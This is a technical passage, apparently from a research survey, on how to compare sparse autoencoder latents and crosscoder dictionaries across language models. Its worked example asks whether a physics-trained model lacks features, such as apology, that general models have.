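The best match is the safer rule for claiming that a latent has no counterpart, because a latent's assigned partner can never have a higher correlation than its best match. The assignment is better for measuring how much two dictionaries have in common, since it can't count one broad latent several times. The choice barely matters for two SAEs trained on the same model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents matched under the two rules, where 1 means the sets are identical. The choice probably matters more for a physics model, where one latent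 for "something went wrong" might correspond to several of the general model's latents.

### Two architectures trained on the same text

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used best matches to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which updates a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Both models have the same tokenizer and learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model, recorded the latents on a million tokens of web text, and searched all of Mamba's layers for each Pythia latent's best match. They ran the same search on a Pythia model trained from another seed, and on a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia:

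| Where they searched for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| SAEs on Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from changing the SAE seed, which alone lowers the average to 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by only 0.02 more. This is good evidence that architecture matters little to which latents an SAE finds. But the two models had the same training data, so it doesn't show what would happen with a physics model.

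The average also combines very different kinds of latent. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and those with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple latents that fire on a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. For more complex latents, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such latents may fire on the same theme but differ in which examples they fire on most strongly. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the latents, and it rated most of those with correlations below about 0.2 as uninterpretable. An apology latent that covers many wordings would probably be complex, so a best match of 0.5 would be unremarkable even between two models trained on the same text.

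For this reason, a single threshold for all latents is a poor test. Wang and colleagues instead subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. For 90% of latents, the difference was between −0.22 and 0.14. The equivalent in the four-model design is a latent's best correlation in P1 minus its best correlation in G2. If the apology latent scores 0.45 in P1 and 0.50 in G2, the difference of −0.05 doesn't suggest that the physics text mattered. If it scores 0.45 in P1 and 0.85 in G2, the difference is −0.40, and the latent should be examined further.

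The study also found that a latent's relative depth mattered more than its layer number. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, and the best match for a latent in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to be near Mamba's layer 8. Some matches fell elsewhere, so a search for a missing latent should include neighbouring layers.

### Comparing groups of latents

Even when individual matches are imperfect, whole groups of latents may have a similar arrangement in both models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Lan, Torr and colleagues, tests this. The researchers paired each latent with the most correlated latent in the other model. They then removed pairs that fired mostly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs usually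 remained.

They then compared the decoder directions of the surviving pairs. They used singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to look for linear combinations of the directions that correlate well across the two models, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) to check whether latents that are close together in one model are also close in the other. Shuffling the pairs gave the chance level for both scores.

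The SVCCA score between the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though still far above its chance level of 0.0004. The directions therefore share a good deal of linear structure, but the distances between them agree only weakly. This is similar to the disagreement over global geometry in the debate about convergence.

Some groups of latents matched better than others. For 24 pairs of latents about emotions in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. For 21 pairs about countries in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chance scores are high for small groups, so a score for a dozen apology latents would mean little without its own shuffled control.

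The scores describe only pairs that passed the filters, so they aren't evidence that the other 80% have counterparts. They could still help to locate a missing latent. If the latents for thanks, regret and politeness are arranged the same way in both models, a linear map fitted to those pairs would predict where the physics model's apology direction should be. Lan and colleagues compared only general models with the same tokenizer, and they list models specialised in one domain as an open question.

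### Different training text after a shared start

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on equal amounts of English text and Python code. They then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents on each model. They counted a latent as persisting if its correlation with some latent in the fine-tuned model was above 0.8 over three million tokens.

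Only 959 of the parent's latents, or about 6%, persisted in either fine-tuned model. The researchers then merged the two fine-tuned models and checked which of the parent's latents had persisted through both fine-tuning and merging. Most were related to code. Of those that had passed through the Lua model, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked indentation or line breaks. One latent that persisted fires when a program assigns a value to a variable, which both Python and Lua programs do.

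This experiment is relevant to a physics model because it deliberately changed the training text. The models had a common parent and either started from its weights or continued training them, which should have made matching easier. If most latents still lose their match, we would expect at least as many to lose theirs between models that start from different weights and share no training text.

But the 6% probably greatly underestimates how many features survived. The 0.8 threshold is above the average that Wang and colleagues found between two seeds of the same model. Horn and Elliott also trained each SAE on text matched to its own model, so the dictionaries differed in their training text. Without a comparison between two SAEs trained on the parent, it is unclear how many latents would have failed the test with no fine-tuning.

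A latent can fail this test without the feature disappearing, as one of their examples shows. A latent in the parent model fires on error-handling code in Python. Its best match in the Lua model had a correlation of 0.41, so it counted as having disappeared. Yet that match also responded to the Python keyword "except", though it was seven times as active as the original on other tokens. The fine-tuned model may have absorbed the feature into a broader one. A physics model could likewise have one latent for apologies, retractions and corrections, so an apology latent would count as missing from it at a threshold of 0.8.

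### How well one model matches itself

Two SAEs trained on the same model show how many matches are possible in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose gave two SAEs the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Because both dictionaries describe the same space, they could compare directions. They computed one assignment from the encoders and another from the decoders, and counted a latent as shared if both assignments gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 latents were shared, and on Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,000 were.

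Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was matched to in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of words. If the two SAEs had been trained on different models, someone might well have reported that one model lacked the concept. Even with nine SAEs trained on the same model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight.

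The share of matching latents also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty than for those that keep only the k largest strengths. They also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, started from the same seed, which could inflate matches between its dictionaries.

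To measure how reliably each latent reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable latents fired less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

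SAEs with the older penalty had almost no unstable latents, but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. They might be better for comparing models, provided the features of interest aren't in the part they fail to reconstruct.

The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another covers it with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, which is a cosine of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, none match, although both SAEs describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data. When 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane, those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others reappeared nearly every time.

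If apologies occupy such a region, a researcher would need to check whether several of the physics model's latents together predict the general model's apology latent. Training one dictionary on both models avoids this problem. For the four models Ognev and colleagues studied, a shared dictionary gave correlations between models 1.8 times as high as matching separate SAEs did.

A third cause of poor matches is too little SAE training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, compares SAEs trained on small amounts of text with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, for three language models. The table below gives the results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The strict column uses the same definition as Paulo and Belrose. The loose column requires only that the encoder and decoder assignments choose the same partner:

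| Tokens used to train the smaller SAE | Strict matches | Loose matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 83.5% |

After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, even though few latents matched strictly. In two of the three examples Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs started from the same weights. SAEs trained from different seeds might agree even less.

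More training doesn't remove the problem completely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each of a model's activations combines a few "atomic" features from a fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to represent the whole set will recover roughly the features that are most common in its training text. Two SAEs trained on different texts should therefore agree on the features that are common in both texts.

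In tests on two large embedding models, pairs of SAEs trained on the same model but on five different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually found no shared directions, and never more than 15%. In another test, about 70% of the latents in an SAE with 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,000 latents.

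This is compatible with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. Large dictionaries may agree on the common features and differ on a growing number of rare ones. If so, an SAE trained on text with few apologies may have no latent for them, even if the model represents them. Peng and colleagues varied only the text used to train the SAEs, so their results don't show how well latents match when the models themselves learned from different text.

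### Reading a 20% match

Suppose that 20% of the general model's latents have a match in the physics model. If two SAEs trained on the general model share only 30% of their latents, then 20% is two thirds of what was achievable, so the low match rate doesn't by itself show that the physics model lacks most of what the general model has.

Following individual latents is more informative. Suppose G1's dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 3,000 reappear in a second SAE on G1 and 2,000 match a latent in P1. If all 2,000 are among the 3,000, the 8,000 latents without a match in P1 include 1,000 reproducible ones. The other 7,000 can't be used as evidence of absence, because they didn't reliably match within G1 either. If 600 of the 1,000 also have no match in G2, that leaves 400 whose absence from P1 might be due to the physics text.

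The two percentages are comparable only if they come from the same rule, threshold and text. Paulo and Belrose's 30% is based on cosines between directions, which would be meaningless between separately trained models, so it can't simply serve as the ceiling for a comparison based on correlations. The ceiling may also differ between physics text and conversation.

The physics model also needs several SAEs, because any one of them may miss the feature by chance. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. If each SAE independently has a 0.75 probability of finding a feature in P1, the chance that four SAEs all miss it is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. For an unstable feature that each SAE finds with probability 0.05, that chance is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Training extra SAEs is therefore very useful for most latents but helps little with the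 least stable ones.

### Matches that an untrained network also gets

Some matches are also poor evidence that both models learned the same feature. An untrained network's activations still depend on the words in the text, so an SAE trained on them can easily have a latent for the word "sorry". That latent would match a "sorry" latent in the general model almost perfectly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on random transformers can have latents that look meaningful. They used a common test in which a language model describes a latent from examples, and researchers check how well the description predicts where the latent fires. The scores were close to those for trained transformers. One possible reason is that each piece of text already contains only a few items from a large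 set, and a random network largely preserves this structure. Another is that the random network adds some of this structure itself.

Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart in other ways. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on a trained and a random Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAE did much better at identifying concepts from a few latents. The random model's SAE scored higher on a test of whether removing the latents for one class leaves the others intact, though Karvonen and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead when the underlying models differ. Reproducibility separated the two more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the descriptions could still score highly.

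In the control most relevant to matching, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a copy whose weights were random except for the word vectors. About 1% of pairs survived their filters, and the geometry of those pairs was hardly similar. The SAEs in this control had learned from only 100 million tokens, and with SAEs of that quality, just 2 to 4% of pairs survived even between trained models. The random network therefore produced between a quarter and a half as many surviving pairs as a trained one. The 20 to 30% that survived with well-trained public SAEs is not a fair baseline for this control.

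A comparison with a physics model should therefore include an untrained network with the same architecture and tokenizer. Suppose four of G1's latents have these best correlations:

| Latent in G1 | Second SAE on G1 | G2 | P1 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "sorry" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| an equation is about to follow | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| apology in any wording | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
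| insincere praise | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The match for "sorry" is no evidence that the physics model learned anything about apologies, since the untrained network's match is almost as good. The equation latent is shared, and training must have produced it. The apology latent is a good candidate for a feature that P1 lacks, because it also appears in a second SAE and in another general model, but its match in P1 is barely better than its match in a network with random weights. We can't conclude anything about insincere praise, since even G1's own second SAE had no good match for it.

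### Neurons instead of latents

Much of this uncertainty comes from the SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can often do without them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks he and others misread it. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

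He attributes most of the apparent mixing to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things. He also disputes that small networks combine unrelated concepts because they lack room. He trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

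If he is right, matching becomes simpler, because a model's neurons are fixed once training ends. There is no second random seed from dictionary training, and one can correlate neurons directly. A physics model might then have one coarse neuron for social remarks, where a general model has separate neurons for apology, thanks and praise.

However, a neuron that is easy to understand may not have a counterpart in another model. Wang and colleagues correlated neurons between Pythia and Mamba and found almost no similarity, although SAE latents from the same models matched well. They also cite earlier work in which only 1 to 5% of neurons recurred across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. These results are a serious problem for matching by neurons, but they don't refute Cammarata. Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's neurons, and both experiments used small, older models,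 while his estimate is for a much larger and more recent one. He acknowledges that the estimate also depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job.

Correlating the neurons of the four models would require no extra training. Comparing G1 with G2 would show how often neurons recur when only the seed changes. If very few do, neurons are the wrong units for this comparison, even if each one is clear. But if an apology neuron in G1 had a close match in G2 and none in P1 or P2, that would be evidence of a difference between the models that doesn't depend on how an SAE happened to divide the space.

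## Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models. Each latent has a direction in both models, so nobody has to match latents afterwards. The seed still affects how the dictionary divides up the features, but the division is the same for both models. The drawback is that joint training favours latents that help to reconstruct both models, while finding features that one model lacks depends on latents that only the other model uses.

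### The pull towards shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this pull by comparing how much a latent reduces reconstruction error with how much it adds to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a latent lowers a model's reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty. If only one model uses it, the loss falls by 2. If both use it, the error falls by 6 and the penalty rises by 2, so the loss falls by 4. A large enough dictionary can include both kinds of latent. A smaller one fills up with shared features first, and an exclusive latent lowers the loss enough to be included only if it captures several things at once, which might be apologies, recipes and football scores.

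In tests on synthetic activations with known features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents fired more often. In comparisons of real base and fine-tuned models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive latents responded to unrelated contexts.

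The pull toward shared latents is probably stronger in dictionaries that keep only the k largest strengths. A shared latent takes up one of the k places, just as an exclusive latent does, but it reduces two errors instead of one. The limit also makes it useful to merge different features. Suppose the general model has an apology feature and the physics model has a feature for mistakes, and the two often occur on the same tokens. One merged latent can stand for both and free a place for something else. It would look shared, and a researcher who read its examples from the general model would wrongly conclude that the physics model represents apology.

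A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and represent a shared feature as two exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, often with similar content. They reproduced this with synthetic features that both models had but that were rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder gave each such feature two latents, one exclusive to each model. If the physics model's apology feature responds to "we regret the error" and the general model's responds mostly to "so sorry", the crosscoder could learn two exclusive apology latents, although both models represent apology.

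To weaken the pull, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same direction in both models. These latents receive only 10 to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret. However, the two models in each pair they studied had a common parent. Separately trained models have no common axes, so it makes no sense to force a latent to have the same direction in both. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention forcing it to have the same length, which would still work.

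### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach and reserve latents for the differences. Their dedicated feature crosscoder works as follows:

1. Before training, divide the latents into three sets: A-only, B-only and shared. In their main setting, 6,554 of 131,072 latents (5%) belong to each exclusive set, and the remaining 90% are shared.
2. Connect each model's encoder and decoder only to its own set and the shared set.
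3. Keep the largest strengths across each batch of tokens, so that an average of 200 latents are active per token.
4. Rebuild each model's activation from the active latents that it is connected to.

The loss is

L = |xA − Σ fᵢdAᵢ|² + |xB − Σ fᵢdBᵢ|² + αL_aux

The first sum runs over the A-only and shared latents, and the second over the B-only and shared latents. The last term, with α = 0.03, trains latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to predict the remaining error, which helps bring them back into use. An A-only latent has no direction in model B, so its relative norm is exactly 1. It also receives no training signal from model B's error, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

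Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts (2.5%) that the other lacked. Concepts varied in how often they occurred, and some tended to occur together. The researchers trained each design on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the experiment with five seeds. They counted a concept as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction of some latent.

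The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when there were more concepts than latents in the dictionary. Real models probably also have more concepts than a dictionary has latents. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, as expected from the pull towards shared latents, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated design. Stopping training early could therefore make a crosscoder miss exclusive features, even if its reconstruction is already good.

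The improvement usually came with more false positives. Some latents in the exclusive sets represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off good for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a few spurious ones. It is less attractive for listing the concepts that a physics model lacks, because every shared concept that the crosscoder wrongly assigns to the general model would be listed as missing from the physics model.

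The synthetic data were also easier to work with than real training data would be. Jiralerspong and Bricken made model B's concept vectors by applying one random matrix and a small shift to model A's. Each shared concept was active in both models on the same examples and at the same strength. Apart from the exclusive concepts and a little noise, a linear map could therefore turn one model's activations almost exactly into the other's. The test resembles comparing two models that have the same knowledge but represent it along different axes. A physics model might represent apology weakly, combine it with corrections, or recognise only formal wording, but the synthetic data contained no such cases. The two models also had equal numbers of exclusive concepts, whereas a general model would presumably have many more than a physics model.

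The dedicated design also did better than the design with designated shared latents. But the version tested forced each designated latent to have the same direction in both models, while the random matrix had given every concept a different direction in model B. The result is therefore weak evidence against designated latents that must have the same length in both models but can differ in direction.

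### Choosing latents jointly or alone

The other joint designs come from work on finding what several models have in common, and they differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, let one model decide at a time. At each training step they pick a model i at random and compute the latents' strengths fᵢ from its activation alone. Every model's decoder then has to rebuild its own activation from those strengths:

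L = Σⱼ |xⱼ − Dⱼfᵢ|

Here Dⱼ contains model j's directions. If the physics model is picked, the latent strengths computed from its activation must also reconstruct the general model's activation. Training therefore rewards the physics model's encoder for activating the apology latent when the text contains an apology, so the encoder learns to rely on any available sign of one, such as the word "sorry".

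Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on the vision models DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. They used an entropy score to measure how evenly each latent fired across the models. The score is 1 if a latent fires equally often in all three and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 latents had the maximum score, and very few scored near 0. Another group scored around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a latent would score if it fired equally often in two models and never in the third.

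Models that use a latent equally often may still use it on different images. When a latent fired in one model, it fired in all three at the same place only 27 to 34% of the time, depending on the model. Between 23% and 38% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in a separate SAE trained on the same model. Thasarathan and colleagues argue that joint training selects concepts that every model represents well. That is plausible, but separate SAEs also disagree when only their seeds differ, so joint training can't explain all of the low overlap. Even after joint training, some latents fired only for DINOv2, on perspective lines and the tilt of a scene.

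*SPARC*, a method from the same area, makes the decision jointly. In *SPARC* (2025), each model's encoder scores every latent, and the method adds up the scores and activates the k latents with the highest totals in all the models. Each model keeps its own strengths for those latents. Suppose there is room for only one active latent:

| Latent | General model's score | Physics model's score | Total |
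|---|---|---|---|
| apology | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| mistake | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Under joint selection, the apology latent is active in both models, although its strength in the physics model is only 0.1. This hides a difference between the models, because selecting latents separately for each model activates the mistake latent in the physics model instead.

Joint selection can also produce high correlations between models that have little in common. Suppose it activates a latent on the same 1% of tokens in both models, and the two models' activation strengths on those tokens are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of half its mean. The correlation across all tokens is still 0.80, because both strengths are positive on that 1% and zero everywhere else. A correlation of 0.80 between separately trained dictionaries would be good evidence of a match, but here it comes entirely from the selection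 rule.

### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that each model could also be used alone. In half of the training steps, the models choose 128 latents jointly, after the rescaling that gives them equal influence. In the other half, one random model chooses for all of them. The loss also rewards rebuilding each model's activation from another model's strengths:

L = average of e(xₘ, x̂ₘ) + average of e(xₘ′, x̂ₘ→ₘ′) + L_aux/32

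Here e(x, x̂) = |x − x̂|²/|x|² and x̂ₘ→ₘ′ is the reconstruction of model m′ from the strengths of model m. The first average is over models and the second is over pairs of different models.

Their four models were Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, and they retrained the earlier designs on the same data:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Median correlation, joint choice | Median correlation, each model alone |
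|---|---|---|---|
| separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| universal SAE | 0.760 | – | 0.000 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| plain crosscoder | 0.574 | – | – |

The variance explained is measured with each model's active latents selected using that model alone, except for the crosscoder, which always uses all four models. SharedSAE explains almost as much variance as the separate SAEs, although it has 32,768 latents in total and they have 32,768 for each model. The crosscoder's average is low mainly because it explained only 0.233 of the variance for Gemma, compared with about 0.69 for each of the others. Gemma's activations are on a very different scale, so the crosscoder might do much better with two models on similar scales.

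SPARC appears to agree best across models when latents are selected jointly, but its median correlation falls to zero when each model selects its own. Ognev and colleagues traced this drop to how many latents each model uses. Joint selection used only about 7,600 latents, and on those the models agreed fairly well even when selecting separately. But OLMo used about 31,000 when selecting alone. Outside the shared set, the two models' activation strengths were unrelated, and the correlation under joint selection did not cover those latents.

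SharedSAE reached a correlation of 0.785, 1.8 times what matching afterwards achieved. That correlation is slightly above the 0.770 that Ognev and colleagues found when they matched two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds. But part of the agreement comes from the loss, since removing the reward for rebuilding other models lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698 in a smaller experiment.

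In a more direct test, Ognev and colleagues took the latents and their strengths from one model and used a second model's decoder to rebuild the second model's activation. They then inserted the result into the second model and scored its next-token loss on a scale where 0 is as bad as inserting the average activation and 1 is as good as leaving the model alone. The average score was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the second model used its own strengths. This is impressive for models from different families, but all four are general models, so there may have been few large differences for the dictionary to miss.

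SharedSAE is poorly suited to finding such differences. Its training rescales every direction to length 1 in every model, so the relative norm of every latent is 0.5. Even if the physics model had no apology feature, the apology latent would still have a direction of length 1 in that model, probably one for words that often occur near apologies. A difference could show up only in when the latents fire, which depends on which latents the selection keeps.

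Ognev and colleagues therefore checked 66 latents that seemed specific to one model by removing the selection and looking at the encoders' raw responses. They took the 50 tokens where each latent responded most strongly in its own model and looked for a response in the other three. They found a response in another model for 41 of the 66 latents and a weak response for one more. The remaining 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in only one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma. A researcher comparing a physics model with a general one should run the same check on every latent that looks exclusive.

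### A dictionary with shared and private parts

Another design learns how to divide the latents instead of fixing the division in advance. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, first bring every model's activations to the same width with a fixed random projection. A single encoder, the same for all models, turns the result into strengths. Each latent j has a gate gⱼ between 0 and 1, which sends a share gⱼ of its strength to a shared decoder and the rest to a private decoder for that model. The reconstruction for model i is

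x̂ᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼfⱼdⱼ + Σⱼ (1 − gⱼ)fⱼpᵢⱼ

Here dⱼ is the latent's shared direction and pᵢⱼ is its private direction for model i. All models use the same dⱼ, whereas a crosscoder gives each model its own direction. The loss has four terms: the error of the full reconstruction, the error of the shared part alone, a penalty when models activate shared latents differently, and a penalty gⱼ(1 − gⱼ) that pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

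On three vision models, the full reconstruction had an average R² of 0.60 and the shared part alone about 0.54, compared with 0.71 for a standard SAE. Zhu and Luo take the small gap between 0.60 and 0.54 as evidence that the shared dictionary contains most of the structure. But the second term of the loss directly rewards this, so the gap is weak evidence about how much the models have in common.

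For a restricted model, that term could also move exclusive features into the shared part. If only the general model activates the apology latent, the shared decoder can still use it to rebuild that model's activations. The penalty for different activations discourages this, so whether apology ends up shared or private depends on the weight of each term. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the division is sensitive to the strength of the gate penalty and that there is no principled way to set it. They also haven't tested the method on language models. For now, the dedicated crosscoder is the better choice for finding differences, because researchers can see and vary the number of latents it reserves.

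### Choices for a restricted model

The size of the exclusive sets largely determines which differences a dedicated crosscoder will find, because sets that are too small have room only for the most prominent ones. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, sets of 1% and 3% contained the main political differences but not some of the narrower ones that appeared at 5%.

If the exclusive sets are too large, training will fill the spare latents with other features. Suppose the physics model has 50 features that the general model lacks, but 500 reserved latents. Training can use the other 450 to represent features that both models have, with one latent in each exclusive set instead of one shared latent. This takes up two of the active places instead of one, but it can be worthwhile when the shared set is full. This seems to have happened with Llama and Qwen, where general topics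 such as hacking appeared in both exclusive sets.

Such duplicates are fairly easy to find by correlating every latent in the general model's exclusive set with every latent in the physics model's. If the apology latent has a close match in the physics model's set, both models represent apology. If it has none, a broader latent in the shared set might still cover the feature, so that set needs checking too.

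The best way to choose the size of the reserved sets is probably to compare against the second general model, G2. Suppose a crosscoder is trained on G1 and G2 with 5% of latents reserved for each, and G1's set contains 300 interpretable latents without partners. If a crosscoder trained on G1 and P1 with the same settings gives 340, few of them are likely to reflect the physics text, but if it gives 2,000, most probably do. The two sets can also differ in size, and it would make sense to reserve more latents for the general model.

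Another option is to force only some latents to be shared. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does this for base models and their aligned versions, with 6% of latents forced to be shared. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to the measured scores to set cut-offs between exclusive and shared latents. This works if the latents form separate groups, but Chaudhari and colleagues found no such groups for two models trained separately. Cut-offs fitted to a single broad hump would say little about which latents are shared.

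The number of latents active per token, k, matters because both models share it. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 200, the study of alignment algorithms used 400, and Ognev and colleagues used 128. In a conversation, the general model may need many latents for social features that the physics model lacks. If k is too small, latents that both models need will often be selected instead, because each social latent reduces only one model's error. If k is too large, latents can have weak, meaningless activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with k at 1,000 and reduced it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, which gave latents time to form before competition became severe.

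Researchers should measure reconstruction error separately for each model and each kind of text, because an average over both models would hide a poor fit to one of them. If the dictionary explains 80% of the general model's variance in conversations but only 40% of the physics model's, the physics model could easily have an apology feature in the 60% that the dictionary doesn't explain.

The mixture of training text also affects which latents are worth learning. A latent's total contribution is roughly the product of how often it fires, how much error it removes per model each time, and how many models it helps. An exclusive apology latent therefore has to fire about twice as often to compete with a shared latent that removes as much error per model. More conversation in the mixture or a larger dictionary would improve its chances of being learned. After training, the choice of text matters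 less for measuring agreement, at least between similar sources. When Ognev and colleagues tested their dictionary on Wikipedia instead of the educational web text it had learned from, the median correlation fell only from 0.785 to 0.72.

### Attaching a restricted model to a frozen dictionary

One could also learn a dictionary from general models, freeze it and attach the physics model afterwards. If someone had already labelled the latents, the labels would carry over. Ognev and colleagues tried this by training SharedSAE on three of their models, freezing it and adding the fourth. They trained only a new encoder and decoder for the added model. In half of the training steps, the original models' encoders selected the latents for each text, and in the other half the new encoder did. Attaching a model took less than an hour on one graphics card, and the attached models reached about 98%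 of the variance explained by their own separate SAEs. Hunyuan-1.8B, a Tencent model that the dictionary had never included, did slightly better than with its own SAE.

A physics model might score just as well, but the score would be very little evidence that it has the general models' features. The attached model gets 32,768 new directions fitted to its own activations, and only the original models' encoders and decoders stay frozen. The new directions can reconstruct features that the general models don't have by reusing latents that the physics model would otherwise rarely need. For example, a latent labelled "knitting patterns" might fire on crystal lattices in the physics model. A researcher who relied on the old label would miss the physics feature and wrongly conclude that the model has a feature for knitting patterns.

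Training one dictionary on both models would also hide the fact that a feature is missing from one of them. Whenever the apology latent is active for the general models, training also uses it to reconstruct the physics model's activation. As with the adapters of Kim and colleagues, the physics model's encoder may learn to activate the latent from the word "sorry" alone, and the latent would then appear to be shared. If the physics model has a single feature for anything that went wrong, its encoder may learn to activate the latents for apologies, retractions and corrections on different words, and the model will seem to have a separate feature for each.

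Freezing the directions too makes it easier to see what is missing. Zhu and Luo used a newly trained linear map to attach CLIP, a vision model absent from their original training, to their frozen shared dictionary. The shared part alone reached an R² of about 0.5, which rose to 0.83 with a new private decoder for CLIP. They didn't show how much of this gain came from concepts that the other models lacked, and some of it could be a better fit to CLIP's activations.

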